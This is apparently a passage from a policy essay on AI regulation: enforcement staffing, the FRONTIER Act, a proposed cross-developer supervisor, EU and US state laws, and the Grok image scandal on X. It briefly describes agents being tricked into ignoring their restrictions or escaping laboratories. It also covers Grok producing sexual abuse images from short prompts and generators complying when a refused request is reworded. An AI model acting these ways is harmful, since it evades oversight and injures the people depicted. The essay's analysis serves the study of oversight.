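Public testers need staff and a budget. The AI Office's enforcement unit has 36 staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. About ten companies develop the most advanced models, so the unit has fewer than four people per company, and fewer still if companies facing copyright questions are included.

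CAISI seems to be in a worse position. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, and two of CAISI's senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had left by the summer of 2026. The June discussion draft would have put CAISI in statute, authorised $100 million a year for three years, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government salaries. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

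The FRONTIER Act dropped all of this. It never mentions CAISI and creates the office of the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing system for IVOs, and would have to hire the staff to write them in that time. The bill authorises no budget for this work. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

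The Under Secretary would also have little independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint them, whereas the President nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the Under Secretary "an at-will appointee with no budget". If an IVO reported that an AI company the President favoured was unsafe, the Under Secretary would have to act knowing that the Secretary could dismiss them the same day. Senate confirmation wouldn't prevent a dismissal, but it would let senators question the person before they took office.

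The same commentary compares two American bodies that investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has duties set by statute and has lasted nearly sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 as a similar body for computer security, existed only under an executive order and had no power to demand evidence. It did useful work, including investigating a break-in at Microsoft. The government dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. CAISI also lacks a statute of its own, so the government could dissolve it in the same way.

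These shortages affect how the jobs should be divided. A small office can check whether a developer published a report on time, but it can't independently repeat an IVO's assessment of a frontier model. If Congress combines private checkers with a weak public supervisor, it will mostly rely on the private checkers.

### A supervisor that watches every developer

Nobody in the table has the specific job of looking for dangers that build up across several companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a supervisor for this, modelled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to the risks that banks shared. Central banks and other authorities now also monitor the whole financial system, an approach called macroprudential supervision.

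The proposal covers the models that developers use inside their own companies, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Laboratories, outside testers and researchers would send reports to a public coordinator, which would pass each one to a group of specialists in an area such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A plan for emergencies would be agreed in advance.

If the same trick makes three companies' agents ignore their restrictions within a week, each company sees only one failure and may treat it as a local bug. The coordinator sees all three, suspects that the models share a weakness, and can warn other companies.

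Mehta would also set safety requirements according to three measures. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, as

*E* = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* how freely it can act and *R* how many systems and people it can reach. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models so far. For a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, *A* of 0.8 and *R* of 0.05, *E* is 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the company connects the model to most of its internal systems and *R* rises to 0.5, *E* becomes ten times as large, though the model itself hasn't changed. The company would then have to add safeguards, such as tighter limits on the tools the model can use.

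Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to hours from independent experts and from those with better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of independent testing count as 200 if done through a public interface and as 1,000 if done with full access to the model's internals. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing unusually fast, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom.

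The formula is hard to use. If supervisors can't tell whether *A* is 0.4 or 0.8 and whether *R* is 0.05 or 0.1, their estimates of *E* can differ by a factor of four. Companies would argue for the lower numbers, as banks did when regulators let them use their own models to calculate risk. International rules now set a floor for a bank's own calculation at 72.5% of a standard one, and Mehta wants a similar standard table for AI. But bank supervisors start from accounts they can audit, and nobody has comparable accounts of a model's autonomy.

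Mehta acknowledges other limits to the comparison with banking. Investors sell a bank's shares and bonds when they lose confidence in it, which can warn its supervisor, but no market continuously prices the risk from an AI model. A central bank can also lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous model has spread. The paper contains no experiments, and its measures could make an uncertain judgment look precise.

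The supervisor could also abuse its position. An office with detailed reports on every laboratory's most dangerous capabilities could use them for espionage, or to punish a company that had fallen out of favour with the government. Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials use the reports, court review of important decisions, and an expiry date after which the system would end unless legislators renewed it. These protections need a statute, but the proposal starts with a voluntary pilot led by the Commerce Department's export control bureau and CAISI. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer might reasonably hesitate to volunteer secrets to it.

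Sharing reports looks much more ready for use than the formulas. It needs a common form, a secure channel and a few specialists with authority to issue warnings, and it would help even if nobody agreed on the value of *A*. The EU's AI Office is probably closest to being able to do this, since it already receives reports from several leading developers. Mehta proposes testing the whole system with exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model by an employee, and comparing the response with what happens today. If a coordinator could warn other laboratories of a weakness in six hours, instead of the three weeks they would otherwise take to learn of it, that would be a good reason to fund one.

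## Whether rules on systemic risk help or hinder protection from individual harms

Officials have limited time, and work on AI agents escaping from laboratories leaves less of it for people whom AI is already hurting. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such critics fear that a focus on catastrophe takes money and political effort away from victims of biased hiring software or faked sexual images. Some add that talk of distant disasters suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the products they sell now.

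Defenders of rules on systemic risk reply that the work these rules require often helps protect individuals too. A developer that keeps records of its tests, monitors how people use its model and reports serious harm will also find evidence of ordinary abuse. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* recommends assuming that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are generally false.

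Rules on systemic risk could help or hinder protection from individual harms, depending on the budget. Suppose a regulator needs $6 million for a secure laboratory and staff, $3 million for tests on weapons and hacking, and $1 million for tests on discrimination. Testing for discrimination alone would cost $7 million, but if a law on catastrophic risk has already paid for the laboratory and staff, adding those tests would cost only $1 million. However, if the legislature provides $9 million in total and puts weapons and hacking first, no money will be left for discrimination tests.

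### What frightening headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophes makes people worry less about present harms. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

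Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the June experiment, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

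One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June, the same comparison showed a rating 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June result, so a true drop of 0.42 looks unlikely.

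These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people stop caring about present harms. They provide little evidence about legislators, whose time is limited. A committee with ten hearing days can't spend nine on each kind of harm, though a participant can rate both nine out of ten. Legislators also hear from lobbyists for years, while the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich.

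### The Digital Omnibus and the high-risk delay

The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on time. At first glance, this timetable seems to fit the critics' fears.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
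| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to the high-risk rules to late technical standards and guidance, national authorities that were not ready, and a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. None of these reasons concerns frontier models. The high-risk rules depend on the standards, guidance and national authorities, while the rules on models need one office in Brussels and a code of practice that experts had finished in 2025. Moving officials in Brussels away from work on cyberattacks would not create an authority to supervise hiring software in a member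 state that lacks one.

The frontier rules could still have contributed in one way. The Commission owed companies some of the missing guidance, and the AI Office might have written it sooner if its staff had not been preparing to supervise frontier developers. Records of how officials divided their time would show whether that happened. Without those records, the better explanation is that the two sets of rules needed different things, and that the timing is mostly a coincidence.

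For some people the delay will last much longer than 16 months. If a company sells a type of hiring software before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the software fairer.

The Omnibus could also help people who face discrimination, because it lets more companies, including developers of general-purpose models, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. However, it doesn't require them to look for bias.

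### Grok and X's risk reports

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, "systemic risk" includes many individual harms. Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to people's well-being. This duty clearly covers the images that Grok made and users spread on X.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs by typing a few words. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. X has filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok.

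The reports also covered child protection narrowly, dealing mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform. One described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

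In a study not yet published, Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. X might argue that Grok is a separate service and doesn't belong in the platform's reports, and the Commission has not ruled on the point. But it would make little sense to let a platform omit a tool that it has built into its own posts.

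The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. It is also asking whether X prepared a special risk report before launching them and sent it to the Commission (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). The case was still pending at the start of December, apparently without preliminary findings on Grok.

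That is slow for the people in the pictures but not unusual. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports only two fines under the Act so far, €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu in May 2026. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, has been no faster. It opened its own investigation of X in January and was still deciding in October whether the company had broken the law (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*).

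The systemic risk duty has helped by letting the Commission open a case without waiting for a victim to sue. But it did not prevent the images, and a fine would not compensate the people they depict. The duty is weak because it lets a company decide what to include in its own risk assessment. A developer that writes its own list of catastrophic risks could also leave some out.

### A ban that followed the scandal

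The Grok case probably led to a new rule protecting individuals. The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal did not ban AI systems that make intimate images. Legislators added a ban after the scandal, and Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* attributes the ban to the outrage over Grok.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market if

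- its purpose is to make such material, or
- users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

A general-purpose image generator that makes fake nude images of strangers whenever a user rewords a refused request would probably be illegal if its developer had ignored complaints about it. It would probably be legal if a user had to retrain it first to get such images. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

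The maximum fine for breaking the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company with turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for breaking the ban, but at most €300 million for neglecting its duties on systemic risk from a model. At least on paper, the EU treats this individual harm as the more serious breach.

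Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect. The operators of such sites may be hard to find, so on the first day the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. In this case, a duty about systemic risk is helping officials enforce a rule that protects individuals.

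Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban or should have enforced the rules it already had. The ban adds to those rules by covering small apps that fall outside the duties on very large platforms, and by letting victims complain to an authority or go to court. But it will have the same weakness as the older rules if cases take years.

The regulation that banned AI systems for making intimate images also postponed protection against biased hiring software. Both harms already affect individuals, so a simple trade-off between preventing catastrophe and addressing present harm can't explain the different treatment. Legislators could ban the image systems without waiting for technical standards or new testing bodies, and the harm was easier to see than bias in hiring.

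### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 law required companies that used "high-risk" AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of traits such as race or age. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or education.

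DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law also drops the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado governor signs SB 189 significantly amending the state's AI law* (2026). The remaining requirements cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

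The old law would have required employers to check their hiring software for bias before anyone applied. A rejected applicant should at least learn about the software under the new law, but she will probably have to pursue a discrimination claim herself under older civil rights law. If she sues, the new law does help her by voiding contracts that protect a company from paying for its own discriminatory use of such tools, so an employer can't simply pass its liability to its supplier.

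Polis voiced concerns about the law and called for revisions as soon as it passed in 2024, according to the National Law Review (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News (2026)). The law was then challenged in a federal lawsuit. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, but no court decided whether the law was valid. The state's attorney general had also said he would not enforce it over the summer.

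Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that worries about overregulation led Colorado to set up the committee that recommended the changes. It cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act as signs of those worries. The EU agreement can't have prompted the committee, because it came the same month Polis signed the finished bill. The federal campaign is a more plausible influence.

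Colorado had no frontier safety rules that could have displaced this law. If the two kinds of rule are connected, it is because they share some opponents. xAI, which challenged the Colorado law in court, is a frontier developer, and the White House objected to both Colorado's rules on discrimination and a frontier safety bill in Utah. Dropping the Utah bill would hardly have reduced their opposition to Colorado's law.

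### Utah's combined bill

Utah's H.B. 286, introduced by Representative Doug Fiefia in January 2026, combined the two kinds of protection. It would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, much as California does. Those with chatbots that children were likely to use would also have had to publish child protection plans, according to a summary from the Better Utah Institute. The bill also included whistleblower protections.

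Covering systemic risk and child safety in one bill is politically attractive because parents who have never thought about AI-designed viruses may still want to know how a company protects their children. A developer can also use the same process to publish its plans for both. The sponsor claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill in an announcement published by Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

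The bill failed despite its popularity. State AI policy experts had warned in January that Fiefia's proposals might cause conflict with the Trump administration (Deseret News, 2026), and the White House later opposed the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, but it may have died in the House, because BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead on 6 March and gives no date for its passing to the second chamber.

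Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that a rule on catastrophic risk can cause a rule on individual harm to fail. President Trump's order of December 2025 excluded child safety from the state laws that it asked Congress to override, so the White House probably objected mainly to the frontier provisions. If so, the child protection plans failed because they were proposed alongside those provisions.

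Fiefia also sponsored a separate bill on companion chatbots, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which a legislator was still trying to amend on 5 March. This suggests that a bill about chatbots alone met less resistance, but the evidence is weak because the two bills covered different companies and duties. Reintroducing the child protection plans by themselves, with the same wording, would be a better test. If they passed, legislators elsewhere would have a good reason to keep the subjects in separate bills.

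### Tests and records that serve both purposes

Some safeguards work against many kinds of misuse. The recitals on the European Union's image ban suggest training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. Developers use the same methods against people who want help with a cyberattack. A company that already watches for hackers can add a check for intimate images fairly cheaply.

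Tests of a model's capabilities for systemic risk are less useful for detecting harm to individuals. A model that refuses every question about viruses may still rank job applicants by ethnicity, and biologists testing it for biological risks are unlikely to notice. Evaluators have to test for discrimination separately, with data on the people the software will be used to assess.

Developers must give information to companies that build on their models, and documentation like this can connect a frontier model to ordinary products. For high-risk products, a further duty requires the model's supplier and the product's maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The Omnibus adds detail to this duty. If a bank found that its lending software rejected too many applicants from one district, the software's maker could use the agreement to ask the model's developer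 whether it had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. But the duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it too is delayed until at least December 2027.

EU officials can use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. If X gave the platform investigators a damning internal report on Grok, X could refuse to let officials use the report in a case about the image ban. This protects companies from having to hand over evidence for one purpose and then facing a different charge, but it also means that officials may have to ask for the same report again.

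Competition for staff may become a problem at the AI Office. Because the Omnibus widened its authority over AI products, the office that watches for escaping agents will also handle complaints about chatbots like Grok. If it received 800 complaints a year about intimate images and spent eight hours on each, the work would take 6,400 hours and occupy about four of the 36 people in its enforcement unit. Work on individual harm would then draw staff away from systemic risk, the opposite of what critics fear. The regulation calls for adequate staff but doesn't set a number.

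### Harm below the threshold

American frontier laws leave the largest gap because they cover only catastrophes. Even 23,000 abuse images would probably not meet the threshold for casualties or damage in California's law. A developer that discovered the images would have no duty under that law to assess or report the risk. The harm to the man whom a chatbot falsely accused of murder is even further below the threshold, and he would have to rely on a private lawsuit.

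Lowering the threshold to a single injury would close part of the gap but could make it harder to spot the reports that need an answer within hours. Legislators could instead keep the catastrophe rules and require a separate, regular count of complaints about individual harm, sorted by type. If complaints about sexual images rose from 40 one month to 4,000 the next, officials would see the pattern while there was still time to act, even though no single complaint involved anything close to a catastrophe. The count would cost little for a developer that already monitors accounts for dangerous use. It wouldn't help people who don't know that AI harmed them, such as most rejected job applicants. To protect those applicants, someone would still need to test hiring software before employers use it.
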